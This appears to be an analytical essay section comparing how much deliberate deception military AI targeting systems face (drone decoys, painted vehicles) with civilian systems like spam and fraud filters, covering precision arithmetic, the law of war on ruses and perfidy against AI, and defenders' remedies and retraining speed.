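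Ukraine also mixes decoys into its attacks, but nobody has published their share. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 15,800 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The ministry counts only drones it says it destroyed and doesn't separate armed from unarmed ones, and Owl Insight considers its data manipulated. Dagens reports that a Ukrainian commander told CNN that only part of each swarm is armed and that his side had sent "hundreds" of decoys. Hundreds would be under 1 percent of the more than 122,000 drones that Russia claims to have shot down in 2026, but he may have meant only his own unit.

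| Share measured | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in all email | 45 percent | 2025 | Kaspersky |
| Fraud in the value of European payments | About 0.002 percent | 2024 | EBA |
| Automated traffic on the web | Over 53 percent | 2025 | Imperva |
| Malicious bots on the web | 40 percent | 2025 | Help Net Security |
| Decoys among Russian drones | 41 percent | September to December 2025 | Anokhin |
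| Decoys among Russian drones | 35 percent | April 2026 | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| Decoys among Russian drones | Unknown, at most 56 percent | November 2026 | Calculated from Owl Insight |
| Decoys among Ukrainian drones | Unknown | 2026 | Dagens |

The figures for decoys are also upper limits for unarmed drones, because some decoys carry a small warhead.

The percentages for spam and Russian decoys are similar, but they measure different things. The spam figure is a share of all email, including mail from friends, shops and employers, while the decoy figure is a share of Russian drones, all of which an opponent sent. The equivalent of the spam figure would be Russian drones as a share of everything on the radar screen, including friendly aircraft and birds, and none of these sources gives that total. The sources also don't show that a trained model sorts the drones, so the figures describe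 what air defences face, whether a person or a program makes the judgment.

### Forty decoys among a thousand objects

A small number of decoys can greatly reduce a detector's precision. In an example with invented figures, a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets and 980 are harmless. The enemy then adds 40 decoys.

| | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 20 | 95 percent | 19 |
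| Harmless objects | 980 | 1 percent | 9.8 |
| Decoys | 40 | 60 percent | 24 |

Before the decoys arrive, the detector's precision is

19 / (19 + 9.8) = 66 percent

and afterwards it is

19 / (19 + 9.8 + 24) = 36 percent

The detector still finds 19 of the 20 real targets, so a test that reports only how many targets it finds would not show the change. The enemy would need 2,400 ordinary objects to lower precision as much, because the detector flags only one in a hundred of them. On average, each decoy causes as many false alarms as 60 ordinary objects. Halving the detector's error rate on ordinary objects would remove about five false alarms but none of the 24 caused by decoys.

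The enemy's share of the input again depends on whether we count all objects or only the flagged ones. Real targets and decoys together make up 60 of the 1,040 objects, or 6 percent, but 43 of about 53 flags, or 81 percent. An analyst who looks only at the flagged pictures therefore sees mostly what the enemy has arranged, while most of what the detector processes is harmless.

The share of hostile inputs can differ between stages of the same military system. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, Danks describes sensors that pick out unusual readings themselves and pass only those to a second AI system. He worries that such a system may not keep the original image, which a person would need to spot a deception. The second stage would also face a far higher share of hostile inputs than the first.

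The same share of hostile inputs can raise a spam filter's precision but lower a target detector's. The filter is meant to flag spam, so more spam means more correct flags and higher precision. If 45 percent of mail is spam and the filter catches 99 percent of it while wrongly blocking 0.1 percent of the rest, its precision is 99.9 percent. Decoys are hostile inputs that the detector is meant to ignore, so they lower its precision.

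### False alarms that somebody chose

The bank's model and the target detector have similar shares of false alarms. Of the bank's 160 alarms, 100 are false, or 63 percent. With the decoys in place, about 34 of the detector's 53 alarms are false, or 64 percent. The bank's false alarms are accidents, but an opponent caused most of the detector's by placing decoys.

When a bank blocks an honest customer's card by mistake, the customer wants the mistake corrected and will answer a text message, while an enemy does its best to stop an analyst from correcting a mistake about a decoy. The bank can also expect roughly the same false alarms next month if its customers keep shopping as before, but the 60 percent in the table will hold only until the enemy builds a better decoy or the army learns to recognise this one.

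The timing of false alarms also matters, even when their daily share stays the same. Suppose a crew can check three alarms every ten minutes. If 24 false alarms are spread evenly over a day, the crew can check each one and still have time for real targets. If an opponent produces all 24 in the same ten minutes as two real attacks, the crew can check only three of the 26 alarms, and each real attack has a 12 percent chance of being checked.

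Russia appears to time its decoys in this way. Anokhin says that strike drones can make up as much as 80 percent of the drones in a small raid. On the night of 5 to 6 December 2025, only 300 of the 653 drones were strike drones, and the other 54 percent were decoys. Attacks with more than 400 drones usually also include missiles, and Anokhin thinks the drones in these attacks are mainly meant to exhaust the air defences so that the much more expensive missiles get through.

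The hit rates don't settle whether the extra decoys help. That night 20 percent of the strike drones hit something, against 29 percent for December as a whole, but the two rates may not be comparable. Attacks near the front or the border are easier for Russia because the flights are short, and some large raids go much deeper into the country. A fair test would compare raids on the same city with different shares of decoys and count both the missiles and the drones that got through.

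An opponent can also choose to cause errors that are expensive for the defender. Soha puts the cost of a Sidewinder missile fired from an F-16 at about 447,000 dollars and that of a Gerbera decoy at perhaps 10,000. Frontliner puts the Gerbera at only 2,000 to 3,000. At either price, shooting one down with a Sidewinder costs at least 40 times as much as the decoy. Recognising the decoy doesn't fully solve the problem because, unlike a plywood howitzer, it may carry explosives.

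### Weather, peacetime and the night of 17 November

All these shares describe systems that had opponents when they were measured, but many systems have none. No opponent moves a storm to fool a weather model, whether the forecast is for a farmer or an air force. A program that predicts when a truck's brakes will wear out also has no opponent shaping its input, whether it is used by an army depot or a delivery firm. An enemy could tamper with the depot's records, as in Lohn's imagined case of the tank oil, but it would first have to break in.

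Even systems built to find an enemy may go years without facing one. Suppose an army uses a vehicle detector for 20 years and fights for two of them. If the enemy shapes 6 percent of the detector's inputs in wartime and none in peacetime, the average is 0.6 percent. A spam filter faces opponents every day of those 20 years. But the average is a poor guide to building the detector, because the army buys it for the two years of war.

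Exposure also varies widely during a war. Kommersant calculates from official reports that Russia's count of downed Ukrainian drones rose from an average of 118 a day at the start of 2026 to more than 500 a day in November. Russia reported downing seven during the day on 13 November and 1,441 on the night of 16 to 17 November. These are one side's claims, but the two counts would still be far apart even if Russia had greatly exaggerated. In Ukraine, attacks had become almost continuous by then, with more than 100 drones by day and up to 200 at night.

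Military systems can face opponents in peacetime too. Nineteen unarmed Gerbera drones flew over Poland in September 2025, which Soha describes as a test of the country's defences. Countries at peace can also stage scenes for each other's satellites. An opponent has fewer chances to act in peacetime, but it can use them to learn how the other side responds.

The share of input that opponents shape therefore varies widely within each setting. Civilian systems range from weather models with no opponents to mail filters for which opponents write almost half of the input. Military systems range from the same weather models to air defences on a night when most of the approaching drones are decoys. No survey covers enough systems to give an average for either setting, so the exact gap between the averages is unknown. But knowing what a system is built to find is more useful for predicting whether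 it has live opponents than knowing whether an army owns it. If it is built to find things whose owners want them hidden, it probably has opponents.

This means that Danks's argument can't be extended to military AI in general. It doesn't refute his claim, which is about machines sent into places that an enemy controls or contests.

### The other 980 objects

Some military systems could still differ from civilian ones because the enemy controls their surroundings. In the 2004 spam game, the spammer could rewrite spam but couldn't change anyone else's mail. An enemy that holds the ground can change the harmless objects too, by parking its trucks among civilian ones, keeping civilians off a road or hanging nets over an empty yard. These changes aren't included in a count of decoys, but they affect what the detector has to distinguish. In the example above, the enemy would be altering the other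 980 objects as well as its own 60.

Civilian opponents sometimes shape the surroundings too. A fraudster who talks a customer through a payment controls much of what the customer believes while making it. A phisher writes an entire fake bank page. If a website learns what a normal visitor looks like from its own traffic, and malicious bots produce 40 percent of that traffic, opponents have helped to define "normal". These cases rule out a difference in kind between military and civilian systems, but most of them are narrower than the military ones. An army can rearrange a whole valley, while a phisher controls only the fake page and not the real bank's site.

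An army also has limited control over what its enemy's systems sense. It can't choose when a satellite passes, hide every wheel track or stop a real gun from getting hot. Military systems don't always operate on enemy ground, either. The radar crews who face the Gerberas work over Ukrainian cities, where their own side places the sensors and decides which aircraft may fly. They face some of the heaviest deliberate deception on record, even though the enemy doesn't hold the area. The enemy has the most control over what a drone senses when it flies alone far behind enemy lines, and Danks's argument is strongest there.

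## Law, account bans and retraining: what the defender can do

An enemy who alters terrain to mislead a drone usually breaks no law, while a phisher who builds a fake bank page commits a crime. Law is therefore the strongest candidate for a difference in kind between military and civilian systems. Defenders can also act directly against attackers, for example by closing an account or bombing a jammer. This lowers the pressure if it removes attackers or makes attempts harder. Retraining the model mainly lowers the attackers' success rate, and it lowers the pressure only if some of them give up.

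### Decoys, white flags and red crosses

The ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), the Red Cross edition of a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on deception in war. Article 37 allows ruses, which are acts that mislead an enemy, or provoke him into acting recklessly, without breaking the law of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, so plywood howitzers and striped trucks are lawful in principle. *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012), a chapter of the Red Cross study of customary law, contains the same rule, and customary law also binds countries that have not joined the treaty, such as the United States and Israel.

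Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means making the enemy believe that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect somebody else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Fighters commit perfidy if they raise a white flag and then shoot the troops who come to accept their surrender, or if they dress as civilians to get close enough to kill. Using a plywood howitzer to draw enemy fire is not perfidy, because it doesn't exploit the enemy's willingness to hold fire. The treaty also forbids misusing the red cross emblem, even if nobody is hurt.

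CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, applies these rules to hypothetical cases of cyber deception. In one, an army builds fake computer networks and enemy hackers waste time breaking into them, which is a lawful ruse. In another, the army hacks the system that shows enemy pilots each side's troop positions and swaps the labels, so the pilots suspend an air strike. This isn't perfidy, because the law of war doesn't protect soldiers from fire by their own side. It may still break the rule against using the enemy's emblems, depending on whether a symbol on a screen counts as an emblem.

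### Lying to a machine

In a third case, hackers pose as a medical provider to gain access to the software in a commander's insulin pump, then kill him with an overdose. Experts disagree about whether this is perfidy, because the hackers deceive only a computer.

The same question arises when a pattern makes an autonomous weapon label soldiers as Red Cross staff. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (International Review of the Red Cross), Kwik (2024) leans towards the view that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, since a machine just executes its program. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if the pattern also leads a human operator to cancel a strike.

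Kwik has since reached a different conclusion, with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei, in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026). They imagine a convoy that transmits humanitarian codes. The enemy's AI classifies it as medical, the weapons hold their fire, and the convoy then launches attack drones. In their view, a system relies on a signal if the signal causes it to hold fire, whatever happens inside the software. Otherwise, they argue, an army whose AI respected medical convoys would be easier to attack than one whose AI ignored them, and armies would have a reason to build less lawful systems. They limit the argument to deliberate deception and don't address systems that learn such tricks by themselves, a question Kwik and Wiese raise in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025).

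The later argument is more convincing because the rule exists to keep signals of protection trustworthy. But it is still an interpretation, and the treaty's reference to the enemy's "confidence" fits a person better than a program.

British lawmakers dealt with the equivalent question for fraud in 2006. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) state that a person can commit fraud by making a false statement to a machine, such as by entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal, even if no other person is involved. Someone who pays with a stolen card commits the offence whether or not the shop assistant is fooled. The fraudster has to be dishonest and intend to make a gain or cause a loss, but doesn't have to succeed. Sending phishing emails in a bank's name is therefore fraud even if every recipient deletes them.

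### When a ruse endangers civilians

A lawful ruse can still get civilians killed. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, recalls the dummy parachutists that the Allies dropped over inhabited parts of Normandy on D-Day to draw German troops away from the beaches. An army that feeds false signals to an enemy's targeting AI could similarly make it detect a tank column where there is only a village.

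Kwik's 2024 article asks when the deceiver, rather than the army that fires, has the legal duties of an attacker. An attacker has to check that the target is military, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Kwik's answer depends on what the deceiver intends or can foresee:

| What the deceiver wants the enemy's system to do | Does the deceiver have an attacker's duties? |
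|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Waste its fire on anything at all | Yes, if the harm is foreseeable |
| Make errors of any kind | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |
| Overlook the deceiver's troops | Probably not |

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, is more lenient. It treats deceivers as attackers if they choose the target or intend indiscriminate fire. If they only foresee indiscriminate fire, they may breach a general duty of care, but the attacker's duties seem to stay with the army that owns the weapon. Kwik would put more responsibility on deceivers because the owner often can't detect a hidden pattern before it takes effect, which would leave nobody in a position to protect the civilians.

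Corn is more doubtful. He finds it hard to equate misleading an enemy with controlling the enemy's weapons, and he worries that shifting responsibility to the deceiver would excuse the army that fired. Kwik's proposal addresses part of this objection, since the firing army must still monitor its systems and check that they are reliable.

Kwik writes about countermeasures designed for AI, but his test could also apply to ordinary decoys. A dummy howitzer in an empty field would raise no difficulty, but one beside an occupied farmhouse might make the army that placed it responsible for precautions. Armies that followed the test would have to give up some deceptions, but most of those used in Ukraine would remain lawful.

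### How much the law deters

Criminal law can reduce the number of attempts, because a fraudster who expects punishment may not try. In an invented example, a fraud brings in £2,000, and the fraudster values the cost of a conviction, including prison and lost income, at £100,000. The fraud stops being worthwhile once the chance of conviction exceeds

2,000 / 100,000 = 2 percent

If the fraudster works from a country whose police won't cooperate, the chance of punishment might be 0.05 percent. The expected punishment is then £50, which is small compared with a gain of £2,000. For state-backed thieves who work for the authorities that could arrest them, the expected punishment is close to zero. The law therefore mostly deters people within reach of the police, and the remaining attackers may be more professional on average.

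Deceiving a civilian system is also sometimes legal, or its legality is unclear. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applied the main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, to attacks on machine learning and found it unclear whether the law covers them. Hacking usually means gaining unauthorised access to a computer, but someone who alters a stop sign so that a driverless car reads it as a speed limit never enters the car's computer. Calo and colleagues want the law to cover acts that endanger people but allow reasonable defences against surveillance, such as make-up that foils face recognition. Companies also invite attacks, as in the 2025 jailbreaking contest.

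The law of war is difficult to enforce too. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes legal guides to international crimes, cites a 1972 ruling by Nigeria's Supreme Court that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations. But it also notes, in an undated commentary on what appears to be the civil-war version of the crime, that no international court had yet produced case law on it.

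Military and civilian law both permit some deception and forbid some, so law doesn't make the two settings different in kind, in the sense that one has a feature the other lacks entirely. But their starting points are very different. Metinvest can show its decoys to journalists, while a phisher has to hide. Criminal law may keep civilian pressure well below what it would otherwise be, though nobody can count the frauds that people never attempted. The legal difference has little practical effect on attackers whom no police force can reach.

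### Which civilian remedies work in war

Companies have remedies that don't depend on catching anyone. Most of them work because the attacker has to use the company's service.

| Civilian remedy | Nearest military counterpart | Main limit of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Close the attacker's account | None against paint or decoys | The enemy needs no permission to appear in the picture |
| Limit attempts | Hide how the system reacted | An attack on a decoy shows that it worked |
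| Hold a payment | Wait for a person to approve a strike | The target may drive away |
| Reverse a payment | Call off a drone before it hits | Nobody can reverse an explosion |
| Check identity | Coded transponders on friendly vehicles | They identify friends, not enemies |

Closing accounts works if each new account costs more than it earns before it is closed. Suppose a spammer pays a dollar for each account and earns a tenth of a cent per message. The spammer makes a dollar of profit if the mail provider closes the account after 2,000 messages, but loses 50 cents if the provider closes it after 500. The provider can therefore make spam unprofitable by closing accounts sooner, without improving the filter. Richer opponents can absorb the cost, like the operators who moved to a new group of accounts after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000.

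Limits on attempts slow down attackers who learn from each result. If a website allows each account ten log-in attempts an hour, 320 attempts would take 32 hours from one account but only one hour from 32 accounts, so limits work best alongside identity checks. An army can't stop an enemy from sending more painted trucks, but it can make the results harder to interpret, much as Facebook does when it delays or varies its response to a spammer. If a drone flies on and comes back an hour later, the enemy soldiers learn less about which paint failed. But the truck, unlike most spam posts, may be gone by then.

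A bank can hold a suspicious payment while it checks with the customer, though this causes a delay. The military equivalent is human approval of strikes, which helps only if the person sees something the model missed. Some stolen money may be recoverable even after it has been sent. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about 45 percent of what the thieves took. An army can't recover a missile wasted on a decoy or undo the harm if it kills civilians.

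Identity checks have the closest military counterpart. Warplanes carry transponders that answer a coded question, so that their own side's air defences can recognise them. But an aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, since it may be an airliner or have a broken transponder. An enemy could also exploit an identity check by copying the right signal, as with the convoy in the Lieber Institute article. Fraudsters do something similar when they trick a customer into revealing a single-use code.

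### Destroying the jammer

Only armed forces can respond to an attack on their sensors by destroying its source. This works well against jammers, which have to transmit strongly and so reveal their position. Two receivers some distance apart can each measure the direction of the signal, and the jammer is where the two lines cross. Article 52 of the protocol allows attacks on objects that contribute effectively to military action if destroying them offers a definite military advantage. A jammer that protects an enemy base plainly meets both conditions.

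The jammer's crew can respond by transmitting only briefly, moving, or setting up a cheap transmitter to attract the missile. Metinvest's fake electronic-warfare station reportedly drew an expensive missile. So trying to destroy the jammer can expose an army to more deception.

The remedy is much less useful against paint and decoys. An army can destroy a striped truck only after finding it, and by then the paint has failed. Destroying a decoy is what its makers want. An army could bomb the workshop instead, but it would have to find the building and weigh the likely harm to any civilians inside or nearby.

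Military defenders may physically destroy their attackers, which a bank can't do to fraudsters. Police can also remove an attacker permanently, by making an arrest, and they usually do less damage. Where destruction works, it should reduce the adversarial pressure on military systems, and it doesn't show that they face more. But the threat of it is unlikely to stop soldiers from trying to hide from drones, because they are already risking their lives.

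### From hours to weeks

A defender who can't remove the attacker can only change the system, and the law may require this. Kwik interprets the law to mean that an army must monitor its AI and intervene if enemy interference makes it dangerous to civilians. Calo and colleagues similarly argue that a company that fails to anticipate attempts to trick its system is as irresponsible as one with poor computer security.

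Zhang and colleagues at RAND describe the response to an attack on a military model as a loop, adapted from a well-known account of how decisions are made in combat. The army observes the attack, works out what is happening, decides on a remedy and acts. Noticing the attack is the least predictable step, though automatic alerts for unusual patterns can help. Developing a patch takes days to weeks and sending it out takes hours, but training people takes weeks.

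The training matters because a patch may not restore trust. Operators who have seen a detector miss a column of trucks may ignore it even after it is repaired, or they may need new rules for when to check its results. Kwik points out that an enemy may want this loss of trust, since a countermeasure that causes random errors can succeed by leading the other side to switch the system off.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why noticing can take longer than everything else. Suppose people review one in every 1,000 pictures that a detector has judged empty, and the enemy's newly painted trucks appear in 20 of those pictures a day. On average, the reviewers see one of the trucks every

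1,000 / 20 = 50 days

If they review one picture in 100, they see one every five days. Writing the patch in one week instead of two would save much less time than this extra checking. A mail provider's users report spam for free. If a spammer sends an advertisement to a million people and one in 10,000 reports it, the provider gets 100 reports, perhaps within hours. The drone's operators won't get such a report from the driver of a truck it missed.

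Retraining also requires examples of the new attack. A mail provider has a copy of every reported message, while a drone that loses its radio link may crash with the only pictures of the new paint. The estimate that an update takes a few hours to send out holds only if the update can reach the machines. That is easy for a server but harder for drones stored in boxes near the front, though an army can at least load the new model onto the next batch.

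Zhang and colleagues compare this with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis kept inventing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat them. They draw from it the importance of quickly recognising that the enemy has defeated a device, withdrawing it and issuing a replacement. The comparison is apt because both sides kept adapting, although replacing a model may only require sending out a new file rather than manufacturing new equipment.

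Withdrawing a system can be worthwhile even before a replacement is ready. A detector that mistakes school buses for military trucks is more dangerous than no detector, and drone pilots can go back to searching the video themselves. A mail provider can't return to manual review, because people couldn't read 14 billion suspicious messages a day, but it can go back to an earlier version of the filter.

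### Who adapts faster

What matters is the defender's speed compared with the attacker's. If an attacker finds a new trick every *A* days and the defender needs *D* days to notice and fix each one, the system is exposed for a share of the time equal to

*D* / *A*

as long as *D* is less than *A*. A filter that needs one day against a spammer who needs seven is exposed 14 percent of the time. If a drone maker needs 30 days and the enemy repaints its trucks every 20, the drones are always behind. This treats every trick as equally good and every fix as complete, so it shows only how the two speeds interact.

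Public figures from the war in Ukraine don't show either side consistently adapting faster. Russia can change its drones about twice as fast as Ukrainian researchers can develop a countermeasure. In the contest over JDAM guided bombs, each side responded to the other within a few months. Both examples involve hardware as well as software, and neither measures how long an army takes to retrain a model. Retraining alone may be much faster.

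Measured times for civilian defenders are just as scarce. Attackers can be quick when they only have to change an account or a setting, as when MiniMax switched nearly half its copying traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours. Finding a new way in can take much longer. The Binance thieves lost their first foothold in June and gained another in September. The winners of the 2021 phishing contest needed 42 days, even though the detectors stayed the same.

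In these examples, a simple change takes hours or days and a new method takes weeks or months, for criminals as well as armies. The civilian defender's main advantage is in noticing attacks, though some card fraud goes unnoticed for weeks, as long as RAND expects an army to spend on a patch.
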